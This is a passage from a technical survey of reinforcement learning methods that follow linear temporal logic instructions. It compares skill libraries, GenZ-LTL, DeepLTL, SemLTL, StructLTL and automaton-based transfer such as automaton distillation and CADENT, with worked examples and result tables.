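Both of the matching rules that Liu and colleagues propose give the answers in the table. The Constrained rule accepts a skill only if every label it allows on the way keeps the new automaton in place and every label that ends it triggers the intended arrow. The Relaxed rule requires only some overlap in each case, as long as the skill cannot trigger failure or end without moving the automaton. If the new task is to visit green and blue in either order, the skill in the last row passes the Relaxed rule because ending on either colour makes progress, but it fails the Constrained rule because that rule requires it to end on the chosen arrow's colour.

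The method deletes every arrow without a matching skill, then looks for a path through the remaining arrows. If there is none, the agent does not start. An agent trained only to reach wood and to reach an axe therefore does not attempt the task above. If a path exists, the agent runs the matching skill with the highest estimated chance of success. If a skill fails to advance the automaton, the agent discards it and tries another, stopping when none remain.

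Liu and colleagues trained an agent on 50 formulas and tested it on 500 new ones, in 19 × 19 grids with nine types of object. The agent completed over 90% of the tasks and never made an irrecoverable mistake. Moves in the grid are deterministic, so a skill that avoided wood when measured will avoid it again from the same cell. Under the Relaxed rule, the hardest formulas to transfer to were those in which one object must not come before another, because they are the ones an agent can permanently fail.

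LTL2Action violated formulas about as often as a random agent, but Liu and colleagues had trained it on the same 50 formulas, far fewer than it is designed to learn from. The result shows that explicit matching needs fewer training tasks, but not how the two methods would compare if each had the training it was designed for.

The user learns from a refusal that a skill is missing, but only after the new task has arrived. In *Transfer Learning for Temporal Logic Objectives*, Santana Rovira (2025) also stores policies for reach-avoid subtasks and defines measures of similarity between formulas. These measures help determine whether the library already covers a new task.

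### Searching the automaton with learned costs

A library needs a separate policy for each skill. *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, by Qiu, Mao and Zhu, presents GCRL-LTL, a method that trains a single network with the goal as an input. The agent practises going to one colour at a time and never trains on a formula. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal by the end of the episode, so without discounting, the value of a goal is the probability of reaching it.

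A second network estimates how well the agent can get from one goal to another in the current layout. The method gives each arrow in the automaton the weight −log V, where V is the estimate for the matching step between goals. Adding the weights along a path corresponds to multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so the path with the lowest total weight is the one the agent is most likely to complete. For example, a path with steps of probability 0.9 and 0.5 has a 45% chance of success, while a path with two steps of 0.7 has a 49% chance. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, chooses the second path, whereas a greedy agent would choose the first because its first step is easier.

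For an endless task, Qiu and colleagues take the weight of the path to an accepting state and add five times the weight of the lightest loop back to it. Their implementation computes all weights once, at the start of the episode, although they note that an agent could replan as it goes.

The policy is trained only to reach goals, so the method adds avoidance while the agent is acting. At each step, it checks the value of heading for each forbidden zone. A high value means the agent could easily get there, so above a threshold such as 0.85 the method treats a collision as likely. It then rules out the action that leads most directly into the zone, picks the best remaining action towards the goal, and in continuous environments combines this with the action that leads away from the zone. The planning weights do not account for forbidden zones, so a path that looks easy may require a long detour.

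### GenZ-LTL

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) makes avoidance part of training. Its method, GenZ-LTL, trains one policy on randomly drawn reach-avoid subgoals. Each time the agent completes a subgoal, it receives another and continues from where it is. The episode ends if the agent enters a forbidden area.

**Avoidance as a hard constraint.** Many methods give a positive reward for success and a negative one for a violation, which lets the agent trade one against the other. Suppose one route to green takes 100 steps with a 5% risk of touching yellow, and a safe detour takes 300. With rewards of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.998, the discount factor that Guo and colleagues use in ZoneEnv, the risky route is worth at least 0.95 × 0.998¹⁰⁰ − 0.05 ≈ 0.73. The detour is worth only 0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, so the agent learns to take the risk.

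GenZ-LTL keeps safety separate from reward. A signal h is 1 when the agent is in a forbidden area and −1 otherwise, and a second value function records the worst case along the trajectory:

V_h(s) = max h(s_t), over all steps t from s onwards.

Taking the maximum means that safe steps cannot make up for a violation. The agent should maximise its reward among the policies that keep V_h at or below 0, and minimise V_h where a violation is unavoidable. This rules out the risky route in the example. The training algorithm only approximates this rule, using a penalty weight λ(s) that a network learns for each state, so violations become rare but can still happen.

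**Observation reduction.** Four colours give few subgoals, but ten give 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120. If colours can overlap, even a simple code for the current subgoal needs n + 2ⁿ bits for n propositions, or 1,034 bits for ten. Guo and colleagues argue that these combinations, rather than the structure of formulas, make generalisation hard.

The method avoids the problem by removing colours from the policy's input. In ZoneEnv, the robot has a set of distance readings for each colour. For the subgoal "reach green, avoid yellow and magenta", the method labels the green readings "reach" and merges the yellow and magenta readings into "avoid" by keeping the shorter distance in each direction. If yellow is 2 metres away in some direction and magenta is 1.2 metres away, the policy receives 1.2. The policy receives no readings for blue, which the subgoal doesn't mention. In LetterWorld, the method marks each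 cell as "reach", "avoid" or "neutral".

The policy can also handle new colours because it never learns about particular ones. An agent trained with four colours succeeded on 96% of a set of reach-avoid tasks, and on 93% when Guo and colleagues raised the number of colours to ten.

The reduction depends on several assumptions about the sensors:

- The observation must split into a part that has nothing to do with the propositions, such as the robot's own speed, and a separate part for each proposition or combination of propositions.
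- These separate parts must have the same form, or differ only by a known transformation, such as a sensor mounted back to front.
- Somebody must design a way to merge them that keeps the relevant information, as the shorter distance does here.

Propositions about the robot's speed or heading don't fit this scheme, and Guo and colleagues describe zero-shot transfer to them as an open problem. For camera images, they suggest first running a perception system that marks the relevant objects. That system would have to solve the grounding problem, which the distance sensors in ZoneEnv solve by reporting each colour separately. Jackermeier and colleagues benchmark six methods and list GenZ-LTL as the only one that does not work from the full observation.

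**Switching subgoals.** When the automaton offers several subgoals, the agent picks the one with the highest V_r − λV_h, where V_r is the expected reward. That subgoal may be infeasible. Under the formula ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta), for example, an agent may head for an overlap between blue and green that does not exist. GenZ-LTL therefore sets a time limit, based on the longest time any subgoal took once training had converged. If time runs out, the agent marks the subgoal as infeasible and tries the next best one, in this case magenta. This is safe as long as the agent stayed out of yellow during the failed attempt. The other methods Guo and colleagues tested on this task had no such mechanism, and their agents often got stuck.

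The agent can run out of subgoals even when the task is possible. It chooses each subgoal without looking further ahead, so an earlier choice may have cut off the only route to success.

### What the GenZ-LTL experiments compare

Guo and colleagues compared GenZ-LTL with GCRL-LTL and three methods whose policies receive more information about the task. LTL2Action encodes the remaining formula, RAD-embeddings encodes the automaton, and DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, encodes a sequence of upcoming subgoals. The table gives average success rates on 16 formulas not used in training. ZoneEnv uses the simple point robot. In each environment, the formulas in the second group are longer and contain more prohibitions.

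| Formulas | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, 1–4 | 98% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| LetterWorld, 5–8 | 95% | 76% | 82% | 65% | 24% |
| ZoneEnv, 9–12 | 99% | 91% | 94% | 88% | 57% |
| ZoneEnv, 13–16 | 98% | 87% | 70% | 70% | 12% |

GenZ-LTL has the highest average in every row, but GCRL-LTL, which also pursues one subgoal at a time, does no better than DeepLTL in any of them. Splitting a task into subgoals is therefore not enough for good results. On formulas 9 to 12, DeepLTL was also faster when it succeeded, averaging 220 steps against 255. Guo and colleagues attribute this to DeepLTL probably having seen the same subgoal sequences in training.

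The testing procedure affects the LetterWorld scores. Jackermeier and Abate had DeepLTL sample its actions from the learned probabilities in that environment, which raises its success rate but also its violation rate. Guo and colleagues removed randomness from the policies at test time.

The differences were larger on endless tasks. When the robot had to keep visiting blue and green while avoiding yellow and magenta, GenZ-LTL had violations in 7% of episodes and averaged 55 visits to accepting states in the rest. DeepLTL had violations in 39% of episodes and averaged 30 visits.

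In a test with a different robot, a simulated four-legged "Ant", GenZ-LTL succeeded 95% of the time on formulas 9 to 12 and DeepLTL 9%. DeepLTL had reached 91% on the same formulas in the table, which used a point robot. None of these formulas is long. Formula 10, for example, requires the robot to reach blue while avoiding magenta and yellow, and then to reach green. The difficulty came from controlling the Ant, which has eight joint torques instead of the point robot's two inputs and can fall over, ending the episode.

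Guo and colleagues trained both methods until their performance stopped improving, with the same settings and network sizes. They acknowledge that the networks may have been too small for the Ant, whose observations and actions have more dimensions. DeepLTL violated the formula in about 23% of episodes and neither succeeded nor broke a rule in roughly two thirds. This suggests that the agent often failed because it couldn't walk well enough to finish, rather than because it misinterpreted the task. Guo and colleagues similarly explain that GenZ-LTL treats falling as a violation of its hard constraint, while DeepLTL only receives a negative reward, which made it harder to learn coordinated walking. The gap between 95% and 9% is therefore evidence that the constraint helps with a body that is hard to control, but it doesn't show much about which method handles unfamiliar formulas better.

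Unlike DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL gives its policy only one subgoal at a time, trains with a hard constraint, and uses reduced observations. Guo and colleagues tested a version without reduced observations on tasks where a forbidden zone lay between the robot and its target. This version was safer than DeepLTL, and adding reduced observations improved the results further. They did not test a policy that receives several subgoals but trains with the same constraint and similarly reduced observations, so the experiments do not show how much of the advantage comes from using one subgoal at a time.

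## Training one policy on whole specifications

A policy given only "reach green, avoid yellow" cannot account for blue coming next. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, give the example of a warehouse robot that must approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer. A robot given only the first instruction cannot determine which shelf to approach.

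The alternative is to give a single network a description of the rest of the task, along with the agent's observations, and train it on many random specifications. The network can then take blue into account when choosing a route to green. All tasks share the same weights, so practice on one can help with others, and the agent can attempt a new specification immediately. But, as Abate and colleagues point out, the ability to handle new tasks has to come from learning alone. What the network learns carries over to new tasks only if tasks that require similar behaviour also have similar descriptions. The methods in this group differ mainly in how they describe the task.

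### Formula progression

The description has to change as the agent completes parts of the task. Formula progression, which Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed in the 1990s for planning, rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, give these rules for progressing a formula through a label σ, the set of propositions that are true at the current step:

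- prog(σ, p) is true if p is in σ, and false otherwise;
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ);
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ);
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ;
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Under the last rule, an "until" formula holds if its right-hand side holds now, or if its left-hand side holds now and the whole formula holds from the next step on.

Let φ be the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)). While the robot is outside all zones, the right-hand side is false and ¬yellow is true, so the rule returns φ unchanged. If the robot enters yellow, both cases are false, so the formula becomes false. If it enters green, the rule gives (¬yellow U blue) ∨ φ. Every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ¬yellow U blue, so φ is redundant and the remaining task is ¬yellow U blue. Entering blue then turns the formula into true. The formulas φ, ¬yellow U blue, true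 and false correspond to the automaton states q₀, q₁, q₂ and q₃, respectively.

Toro Icarte and colleagues used progression to share experience within a fixed set of tasks. Their algorithm, LPOPL, progresses every formula in the set through every possible label until no new formulas appear, then learns a separate Q-function for each formula it has found. "Green, then blue" and "magenta, then blue" both progress to "blue", so these two tasks need three Q-functions. After each step in the environment, the algorithm updates all the Q-functions, much as a reward-machine learner does with counterfactual experiences. If the step progresses formula ψ to ψ′, and ψ′ is neither true nor false, the update is

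Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a) ],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over next actions a′. The value of reaching a particular green zone therefore includes the value of continuing to blue from there.

On ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid, LPOPL converged to the optimal reward, while a hierarchical method that learned one skill per proposition levelled off below it. The gap was largest on five maps that Toro Icarte and colleagues had picked from 1,000 because short-sighted choices hurt performance most on them, but it also appeared on random maps. The researchers then removed unnecessary ordering from the tasks, for example by letting the agent collect grass before or after making a plank. This raised the optimal reward by 8%.

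LPOPL needed 27 Q-functions for the ordered tasks and 34 for the rewritten ones. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the length of the formula. LPOPL also has no Q-function for a formula outside its set, so most new tasks require more training.

### Encoding the formula

A network can handle unseen formulas only if it receives the formula as input. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, build a different network for each formula out of shared parts. They train one small recurrent network, whose memory carries over from step to step, for each operator and each proposition, and connect these parts according to the formula's tree structure. The running example contains "until" twice, and both copies use the same weights. The parts pass information up and down the tree, and the part at the top determines the action.

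Random formulas turned out to be poor training material because almost any behaviour satisfied most of them. In a test domain where the agent writes a string of 15 symbols, Kuo and colleagues therefore discarded every formula that more than 0.0001% of strings satisfied. They also discarded formulas that were too similar to the ones they came from. Training on 10,000 of the remaining formulas gave these success rates:

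| Formulas | Network assembled from the formula | Formula compressed into one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 97% | 65% |
| New, 1–10 elements | 90% | 74% |
| New, 10–15 elements | 60% | 39% |
| New, 15–20 elements | 39% | 23% |

Success on new formulas of similar length rose from 65% with 1,000 training formulas to 90% with 10,000. Kuo and colleagues fitted a logarithmic curve to their results and predicted near-perfect performance at about 24,000 formulas. But a logarithmic curve keeps rising past 100%, so its predictions are unreliable near that limit.

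The network receives the same formula throughout the episode, so it has to keep track of which parts it has completed. When Kuo and colleagues removed the recurrent connections, success on the training formulas fell from 97% to 1%. Jackermeier and colleagues point out that keeping the formula fixed makes the policy non-stationary, meaning that the best action for a given observation and formula changes during the episode. Such policies are generally hard to learn.

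LTL2Action avoids the problem by progressing the formula at every step and giving the policy only what remains. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that some optimal policy then needs no memory of its own. The policy receives the formula as a syntax tree, with operators at the branching points and propositions at the ends. Vaezipoor and colleagues also write such trees in prefix form, with each operator before its parts. The running example becomes

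(until, (not, yellow), (and, green, (until, (not, yellow), blue))),

which has nine nodes. After the robot enters green, only four are left. A graph neural network gives each node a vector, then repeatedly updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The final vector at the top of the tree represents the whole formula, and the policy combines it with the observation. Vaezipoor and colleagues found that this worked better than reading the formula as a sequence of symbols.

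Agents learned faster in new environments when they started with a graph network that had been pretrained without a robot or a map. During pretraining, the agent picks one proposition to make true at each step and tries to satisfy the formula as quickly as possible.

Jackermeier and colleagues object that the network still has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean, although standard algorithms can translate these operators into an automaton. Progression also gives no positive reward for endless tasks such as G F green.

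### Encoding the automaton

*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) gives the policy the automaton itself, encoded as a graph. Over finite traces, automata can express more than LTL. For example, a two-state automaton can express "toggle the light switch an even number of times", which no LTL formula can.

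If a task has several requirements, the method keeps a separate automaton for each and joins them with an "and" node. Five automata with four states each together have 20 states, whereas merging them into one could produce 4⁵ = 1,024. After each step, the method moves every automaton's starting state forward and reduces the automaton to its smallest equivalent form, so the graph represents only the remaining task.

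There is no obvious way to choose random automata for training. Yalcinkaya and colleagues use the fact that every path through an automaton is a chain of reach-avoid steps. They generate a random chain and redirect some of its arrows at random, which can add shortcuts and loops back to earlier stages. They then simplify the result, which they call a reach-avoid derived (RAD) automaton. They first train an encoder on these automata in an exercise like the one for LTL2Action, then freeze its weights while a policy learns to act in the real environment.

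In LetterWorld, policies with a frozen, pretrained encoder completed over 95% of random RAD tasks on average, while policies without pretraining barely learned. Freezing the encoder also worked better than continuing to train it. In another test, a policy trained only on sets of up to five single-step requirements still completed about 90% of RAD tasks, many of which have several steps. The encoder had already trained on multi-step tasks, so the result mainly shows that an agent can learn the structure of tasks separately from how to move.

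Yalcinkaya and colleagues also compared their policy with LTL2Action policies that specialised in one of two families of tasks. The RAD policy matched the specialist at 100% on one family and sometimes outperformed a specialist on its own tasks. But the researchers had pretrained the LTL encoder on only those two families, because they had no equally broad way to generate useful random formulas. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of training tasks as well as the choice between formulas and automata. In ZoneEnv, the RAD policy did worse on tasks with five or more steps, possibly because it ran out of time.

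These automata read finite traces, so they cannot represent endless tasks. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata to cover all of LTL. It begins with the same depth-first search as the subgoal methods, but gives the policy the whole list of subgoals on a path instead of only the first. In q₀ of the running example, the policy receives "reach green, avoid yellow" followed by "reach blue, avoid yellow". In q₁ it receives only the second item. For an endless task, the list repeats the loop a fixed number of times.

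Each item in the list has a set of labels to reach and a set to avoid. The network learns a vector for every label, combines the vectors in each set, and reads the list backwards so that the current subgoal comes last. If the automaton has several possible paths, a value network estimates which list the agent is most likely to complete. The policy therefore receives one full plan at a time, without the alternatives.

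Some endless tasks, such as F G green, also require the agent to commit. The agent must eventually enter green and never leave, but no finite trace shows that it has entered for the last time. The automaton therefore has a jump between its states that the agent can take without moving. After the jump, leaving green counts as failure. DeepLTL adds this jump to the agent's actions, so the policy learns when to take it.

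Abate and colleagues, including the two who wrote DeepLTL, criticise it for building the entire automaton and listing every accepting path before the agent can act. Their method, SemLTL, builds each automaton state only when the agent needs it. It relies on newer translation algorithms that label each state with the formulas it represents. The main formula is the remaining task, which progression updates. A second formula tracks recurring requirements. For G F green, the main formula never changes, but the second is F green, which becomes true on each visit to green, triggers a reward and then resets.

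SemLTL turns these formulas into numbers using features that Abate and colleagues designed by hand. One feature, called trueness, replaces each temporal part of a formula with a true-or-false variable and calculates the fraction of assignments that make the result true. The formula F red ∧ F G yellow becomes x ∧ y, which is true for one of four assignments, so its trueness is 0.25. After the agent visits red, only F G yellow remains, with a trueness of 0.5. Visiting red thus raises trueness by 0.25, while visiting yellow first leaves it unchanged. Another feature estimates which propositions will matter later, so the policy can take yellow into account on its way to red. Trueness is a rough measure, since the impossible task F red ∧ G ¬red has the same trueness as F red ∧ F G yellow.

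The next table gives average success rates from Abate and colleagues' experiments. The small tasks come from the DeepLTL paper. The larger tasks offer several alternative chains of reach-avoid steps, and their version of ZoneEnv has eight colours instead of four. A dash means the method had produced no action after ten minutes.

| Tasks | States in the full automaton | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
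|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, small | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4.1 |
| LetterWorld, 6 chains of 4 steps | 1,072 | 12% | – | 91% | 6.8 |
| ZoneEnv, small | 9 | 52% | 93% | 92% | 3.4 |
| ZoneEnv, 3 chains of 3 steps | 83 | 66% | 98% | 93% | 5.1 |
| ZoneEnv, 8 chains of 4 steps | 1,162 | 39% | – | 79% | 6.7 |

On these finite tasks, DeepLTL does at least as well as SemLTL whenever it can list the paths in time. On the endless tasks where DeepLTL finished its search, SemLTL visited accepting states more often on average. SemLTL and LTL2Action track the same progressed formula on finite tasks, so comparing them is more informative about encodings. Abate and colleagues attribute the difference between these two methods, such as 91% against 12% in the second row, to how each encodes the formula.

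### When several propositions are true at once

DeepLTL learns a separate vector for each label, which works well when zones never overlap. It works less well in Warehouse, where several propositions can be true at once. The vector for holding a vase and a crate in region A has no built-in connection to the vector for holding only a crate there, so practice with one doesn't directly help with the other.

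StructLTL, the method of Jackermeier and colleagues, replaces each set of labels with a short Boolean formula. Suppose there are four propositions, a, b, c and d, and the labels that advance the automaton are {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. These are exactly the labels that contain a but not c, so the formula a ∧ ¬c describes the whole set. A standard algorithm for simplifying digital circuits finds such formulas.

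The network learns one vector per proposition and a transformation for "not". It adds the vectors inside each "and" and transforms the sum, then does the same for each "or". A policy that can achieve a and b separately has therefore already learned part of what it needs for a ∧ b. An earlier version by Jackermeier and colleagues encoded each formula with a graph network instead. In later tests in Warehouse, a graph network learned quickly at first but became unstable as training went on.

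StructLTL accounts for later subgoals with an attention mechanism, which adjusts the vector for the current subgoal using a weighted mixture of the vectors in the list. More distant subgoals get less weight.

Jackermeier and colleagues trained every method with ten random seeds. The table shows the average of the success rates they report for finite tasks in Warehouse. They ran GenZ-LTL without its observation reduction, which does not work in this environment.

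| Warehouse tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five simpler tasks | 56% | 94% | 89% | 94% |
| Five tasks with complex combinations | 27% | 60% | 61% | 92% |
| Six tasks with unseen combinations | not tested | 41% | 63% | 92% |

One task in the second row is to pick up a crate, carry it to region B without putting it down on the way, and leave it there. The tasks in the last row require three propositions to be true at once, while the training tasks required at most two.

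DeepLTL matches StructLTL on the simpler tasks and falls behind when combinations matter, as expected from the argument for Boolean formulas. Looking ahead probably contributed less to these results, because in Warehouse the researchers set the attention penalty so high that it divides the weight of the next subgoal by about 150 before any learned adjustment.

Their ZoneEnv results help explain GenZ-LTL's earlier lead over DeepLTL. The table averages five tasks that Jackermeier and colleagues do not single out as requiring the agent to look ahead.

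| Method | Success rate | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL with reduced observations | 96% | 140 |
| StructLTL | 96% | 163 |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 211 |
| GenZ-LTL without reduced observations | 91% | 204 |

Without reduced observations, GenZ-LTL performs about as well as DeepLTL, even though it still handles one subgoal at a time and trains with its hard safety constraint. Most of its advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come from the reduced observations. StructLTL reaches the same success rate with full observations but takes longer routes.

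### From short tasks to longer ones

StructLTL gives a reward of 1 for completing the whole list of subgoals, −1 for a violation, and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent would almost never earn the positive reward on a long task by chance, so most of these methods use a curriculum that starts with easy tasks and moves to harder ones as the agent improves.

Jackermeier and colleagues use the same curriculum for DeepLTL and StructLTL. In ZoneEnv, the agent first learns to reach one colour, then two in order, then one while avoiding another, then two in order with something to avoid at each step. It moves to the next stage when its success rate over the latest 256 episodes reaches 90% or 95%, depending on the stage. In three further stages, the agent must avoid several colours at once, and some tasks require it to stay in a zone for 30 and later 60 steps. The agent trains on randomly generated lists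 of subgoals and needs no LTL formula until test time.

LTL2Action needs a different curriculum because its policy takes the formula's syntax as input. Jackermeier and colleagues found that training had to include varied formulas from the early stages on, since the policy can learn an operator only from formulas that contain it.

Curricula can also select tasks within a stage. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) trains skills that take the later subgoals in a list as input, and adds one subgoal to the lists whenever the average success rate passes a threshold. For each episode, it generates several random lists and picks the one with the lowest predicted value, so the agent trains more on tasks where it is predicted to do badly.

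In Warehouse, StructLTL also learned when trained only on final-stage tasks, but more slowly and with lower final performance. Even in the final stage, no list has more than two reach-avoid subgoals. A policy given a list of five at test time is therefore outside its training range until it has completed the first three.

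## Carrying experience between environments through a shared automaton

A policy trained on whole specifications can be applied to new formulas, but its network still takes the sensor readings and outputs the actions of one environment. The automaton doesn't depend on those readings or actions. If a small grid and a continuous plane both contain green, blue and yellow zones, the running example, ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)), has the same four automaton states in both. Entering green in q₀ is the same event whether the agent chooses "left" or sets two motor speeds to get there. A teacher agent can therefore attach what it has learned to the automaton, and a student agent can use it in a different environment.

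Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues (2023), in *Automaton Distillation*, treat the automaton as a common language in this sense. Their student receives an early estimate of how much each step of the task is worth, but it still has to learn how to move, unlike a robot that runs another robot's policy directly.

### Averaging the teacher's values

The teacher is a deep Q-network trained in the product of its environment and the automaton. It keeps its recent experience in a replay buffer, a store of past steps for further training. The method groups these steps by the automaton state ω and the label σ that the agent met next, then averages the teacher's Q-values within each group:

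Q_avg(ω, σ) = (sum of Q_teacher(s, a) over the group) / (number of steps in the group).

Suppose the buffer contains three entries into green from q₀, with Q-values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The arrow from q₀ to q₁ then gets their average, 0.7. The resulting short table contains no cells, coordinates or actions.

The student's ordinary Q-learning target is T = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Automaton distillation mixes in the teacher's average:

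target = β · Q_avg(ω, σ) + (1 − β) · T, with β = 0.999ⁿ,

where n is the number of times the student has trained on that transition. At first β is 1, so the student simply adopts the teacher's number. After 1,000 visits β is about 0.37, and after 5,000 it is about 0.007. If the student's own target for entering green is 0.5 after 1,000 visits, the mixed target is 0.37 × 0.7 + 0.63 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57.

Each combination of automaton state and label has its own count. Steps outside all zones are common, so the teacher's influence on them fades quickly. This does little harm, because the teacher has only one average for all such steps in q₀, wherever the agent is standing. The teacher's influence lasts longer on rare events, such as entering green.

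For continuous actions, the student uses TD3, an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside its value networks. The mixing rule stays the same, but T uses the action the policy network proposes instead of maximizing over all actions. *RLAF* (2025), a method for learning from automaton feedback, uses the same averaging and mixing.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Singireddy and colleagues prove that the tabular version of the method converges to the optimal Q-values, however poor the teacher's averages are. Their proof splits the student's Q-value into one part from the student's own experience and another from the teacher. The first part converges as in ordinary Q-learning. The second approaches β times the teacher's average, which is constant, so this part shrinks to zero as β does.

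The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, rewards with bounded variance, suitably decreasing learning rates and a β that tends to zero. With β = 0.999ⁿ, β tends to zero for a transition only if the student keeps encountering it. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so negative transfer, in which transferred knowledge makes learning slower or worse than starting afresh, remains possible before convergence. The experiments use neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

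The method also assumes that teacher and student have the same objective, expressed by the same automaton, though their environments may differ in size, layout, states and actions. If the student's task adds a visit to magenta, the teacher has no average for the arrow for that visit. Each environment also needs its own labelling function, and if a label is wrong, the student would get credit for a step it has not made.

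### Values from the automaton alone

The version with a trained teacher is called dynamic transfer. Static transfer, which needs no teacher, replaces Q_avg with values computed for each arrow. Like the planner in a skill machine, it computes these values without using the environment, in this case by Q-learning on the automaton. This takes very little compute, but it counts every arrow as one step, however far the agent has to travel.

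Singireddy and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that an agent can complete by observing either a then b, or c then d then e. Suppose a is 5 steps from the start and b is 15 steps from a, while c is 3 steps from the start, d is 3 steps from c, and e is 3 steps from d. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for finishing, the two versions assign the following values to the first arrow of each route.

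| Route | Arrows | Steps in the environment | Static value | Value from a well-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| c, d, e | 3 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

Static transfer favours the longer walk. The teacher has experienced the distances, so its discounted values favour the shorter one.

The automaton for Diamond Mine, one of the test tasks, omits the time spent collecting iron rather than a distance. The agent must bring home either one diamond or ten pieces of gold. Mining the diamond requires a pickaxe, which takes wood and 30 pieces of iron to make, but the formula does not mention iron. The diamond route in the automaton therefore has three arrows (wood, diamond, home), while the gold route has eleven. With γ = 0.9 and counting only the reward of 100 for finishing, the first arrow has a value of 81 on the diamond route and 35 on the gold route.

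In Blind Craftsman, the automaton does not track how many tools the agent has made. The agent has to make three tools, each from one piece of wood, and then go home. It can carry only two pieces at a time, so it must alternate between collecting wood and visiting the factory. The formula requires a factory visit after every visit to wood, and requires "three tools made" and "home" to be true together at some point. The resulting automaton has four states and a loop between wood and factory. From the starting state, it accepts immediately if the agent is home with three tools. A planner that uses only the automaton therefore finds a route with a single transition, which an agent without tools cannot take. Picking up wood looks like a detour to this planner because it adds an obligation to visit the factory. The skill machine that looked for a place that was both coffee machine and office failed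 for a similar reason.

A designer could remove the loop by adding automaton states that count the trips, but this requires knowing the maximum number of trips in advance, which may differ between two environments with the same objective. Singireddy and colleagues therefore keep the loop. They warn that an agent using existing methods based on the automaton alone may then take longer to train than one that starts without transferred knowledge.

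Dynamic transfer reduces these errors because the teacher's values include the time it needed to finish, but it cannot remove them entirely. The first and last trips to the factory may use the same arrow, so the average combines values from early and late in the task. The teacher's averages can also favour the wrong route if gold is plentiful in its environment but scarce in the student's. Singireddy and colleagues therefore expect dynamic transfer to work when the best policies in the two environments follow similar paths through the automaton.

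### From a grid to a larger grid and to continuous movement

Singireddy and colleagues trained each teacher on a random 7 × 7 grid and each student on a separately generated 10 × 10 grid. Besides Diamond Mine and Blind Craftsman, they used Dungeon Quest, in which the agent must find a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. Agents received a reward of 1 for each item, 100 for completing the task and −0.1 per step, and trained for up to two million steps.

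Averaged over 20 runs, automaton distillation did better on all three tasks than ordinary Q-learning, Q-learning in the product, and a reward-machine learner with counterfactual experiences. Students also converged faster in a version of Blind Craftsman that added obstacles to the student's environment. Both static and dynamic transfer reduced training time, so an automaton can still be useful when its distances are inaccurate. Dynamic transfer also requires training a teacher, which is easiest to justify if the teacher's environment is much easier to explore or if several students can use the same averages.

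In the continuous tests, the student moved around a square 7 cm wide and collected an object by coming within 0.4 cm of it. Students with a teacher from the grid converged substantially faster on all three tasks than students trained from scratch with TD3. This is good evidence that the values can transfer between different kinds of state and action spaces. But the only comparison was with learning from scratch, because the other transfer methods the researchers considered require similar states or actions. The results are learning curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to compare with that of other methods.

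A teacher's value also depends on how many steps its own environment requires. If the student needs ten times as many steps to cover the same route, the teacher's values will be too high for the student. This error shrinks only as the student gains experience and β declines.

### Adding advice about actions

An average on an arrow tells the student that green is worth reaching, but not which way to go. Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026), in *CADENT*, add the teacher's action probabilities for each automaton state. They then weight the student's experience against the teacher's guidance:

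change in Q = α · [ w · δ + (1 − w) · (reward for automaton progress + action advice) ],

where δ is the gap between the student's usual learning target and its current estimate. The weight w is close to 0 while these gaps are large and rises towards 1 as they shrink. CADENT keeps a separate w for every state and action, so a student can rely on its own judgement in familiar places and on the teacher elsewhere.

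Across four tasks, CADENT needed 40–60% fewer interactions than the alternatives to reach a given performance. In one task, where an underpowered rover must build up momentum to collect parts on a hillside, CADENT reached the best path length by episode 400, while automaton distillation alone took more than 700 episodes. With w fixed at 0.5, the student learned quickly at first but ended with a worse policy, which suggests that the changing weight helps it improve on the teacher.

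The added advice makes transfer less flexible. Teacher and student must have the same actions, so unlike automaton distillation, CADENT cannot transfer from a teacher trained on a grid to a student that moves continuously. Its action advice depends only on the automaton state, so the student gets the same advice at every position until that state changes. Because w measures whether the student's estimates have settled, not whether the teacher is right, bad advice can still dominate early training.

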